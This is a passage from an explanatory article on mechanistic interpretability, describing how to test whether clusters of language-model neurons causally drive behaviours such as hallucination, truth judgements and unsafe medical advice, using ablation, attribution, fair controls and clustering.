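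4. Do the same for groups of correlated neurons that the probe did not select.
5. Repeat the interventions on unrelated text, to check for general damage to the model.

Testing members only one at a time can be misleading. Suppose each of six neurons adds 0.5 to a signal, and the model shows the behaviour whenever the total is at least 1. Any two neurons are enough, so removing up to four doesn't change the behaviour. All six single-neuron tests would be negative even though the group fully controls the behaviour.

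The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" work in a similar way, though less neatly. The researchers kept four other feedforward neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest in the six layers. They then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons, measuring the KL divergence from the normal next-word probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities don't change.

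| Neurons kept, out of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it changes little when the other five are present. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

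Testing every subset takes 4,096 combinations for 12 neurons and about a trillion for 40. Even testing only pairs can take too many combinations when the list is long. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), sparse probes for hallucination in four language models kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, and the longest list has about seven million pairs. Grouping the neurons into clusters would make such a list much easier to test.

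Other parts of the model can also hide some of the effect of removing a cluster. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Many later neurons and other directions partly counteracted these core neurons, and did so less when the researchers weakened the core signal. Roughly speaking, if a core neuron adds 5 units to an answer's score and this counteracting effect subtracts 2, removing the neuron removes both, so the score falls by only 3.

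Ahmad and colleagues found that this response was close to a straight line:

contribution of a later direction = baseline + γ × dose

A dose of 1 is the core neuron's normal activation, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that those directions opposed the core neuron. Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose that varies from prompt to prompt, so its effects are hard to compare across neurons. Swapping in activations from the paired prompt, at several strengths, is a better default for clusters too.

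### Choosing fair controls

Random neurons are a weak control because they may be inactive. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) matches its random neurons by layer, and in one study also uses neurons with high activations but a low estimated effect as controls. It treats an interaction between neurons as real only if it exceeds both 5% of the full effect and three times the measured numerical noise. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) matches controls on activation size as well as layer, and draws 20 sets of each kind of control.

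A harder test uses neurons that correlate with the selected ones as controls, which the interventions on hallucination neurons did not do. With clustering, the closest correlates are already inside the selected cluster, so the controls have to come from the nearest unselected clusters, in groups of the same size. For the medical cluster, a good control would be another group that tracks medical text about as well.

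The results could then fall into these patterns:

| Whole cluster | Single members | Correlated controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | All small | Small | The model uses the cluster, and its members are partly interchangeable |
| Large | One large | Small | One neuron does most of the work |
| Large | Any | Large | The selected cluster is not special, or the intervention causes general damage |
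| Small | All small | Small | The cluster only predicts the behaviour, or neurons elsewhere can replace it |

Disabling a cluster could also damage the model generally. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes four neurons in each of two small Llama models. Disabling any one, two or three of them did mild harm, but disabling all four increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Damage that severe would remove almost any behaviour, so a large effect on refusals would not be evidence that the model uses those neurons specifically for refusing.

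A small effect in the last row doesn't prove that a cluster is unused. If two clusters can each produce the behaviour, removing only one leaves the behaviour unchanged. The researcher could then remove both together, or remove everything else in their layers and see whether the selected cluster is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

Instead of selecting neurons with a probe and testing them afterwards, a researcher can select them by their estimated effect on the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Each example comes in two versions, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the outcome m is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. A neuron's attribution is

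(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where v(x) and v(x′) are its activations on the two versions. The derivative estimates how much the outcome would change per unit of activation. It comes from a version of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as linear around each input, which takes one backward pass instead of a separate run for each neuron.

Unlike a probe, attribution uses a derivative, so a neuron that tracks a topic perfectly has an attribution of zero if nothing later in the model depends on it.

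The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of examples and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs, removing neurons by setting them to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. The behaviour survived when the model kept only these neurons and almost vanished when they were removed. With a different way of estimating attributions, circuits made of feedforward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the layers' outputs. This supports using neurons as the candidates, although the four templates used in these tests are much simpler than ordinary text.

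On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same approach found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six. But changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, so changing the whole group was not always necessary.

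Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping by clustering neurons according to which input words drive them and which output words they promote. Clustering by activation alone can put a neuron that promotes an answer together with one that suppresses it, so the effects of intervening on both could cancel out. With 64 clusters, their method put almost no pairs with fully opposite effects in the same cluster, while standard methods applied to the same information did so for 10% to 23% of pairs.

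On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a single cluster usually made little difference, but removing one for capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%, and removing one for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7%.

A second experiment, on unsafe medical advice, shows that correlation is a poor substitute for intervention even with clusters. Arora and colleagues correlated each cluster's attribution with the rate of unsafe answers across variants of a prompt, then set the cluster to zero on the original prompt. For three of the five clusters they list, the rate moved in the opposite direction from what the correlation suggested. One had a correlation of −0.57, so removing it should have made unsafe answers more common, but the rate fell from 28% to zero. They used only 50 answers per condition, but a drop that large is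 unlikely to be chance.

Selecting neurons by their effect can also miss redundant ones. In the threshold example, a small change to any one of the six neurons doesn't change the output, so all six derivatives are zero. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons by their joint effect and finds more influential sets than ranking them by their individual effects does. Effects also depend on the prompts, and selecting by effect will miss a concept that never affects the chosen outcome, even if the model uses it elsewhere.

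Correlation clusters could still be useful here. To a first approximation, the effect of changing a whole cluster is the sum of its members' attributions. Thirty neurons with attributions of 0.1 each would all fall below a cut-off of 1, but their cluster would total 3. A researcher could cluster on unlabelled text, rank the clusters by these totals, and intervene on the top few. The attributions must keep their signs when added. A total near zero may come from large opposite effects that cancel, so such a cluster needs splitting before anyone rejects it.
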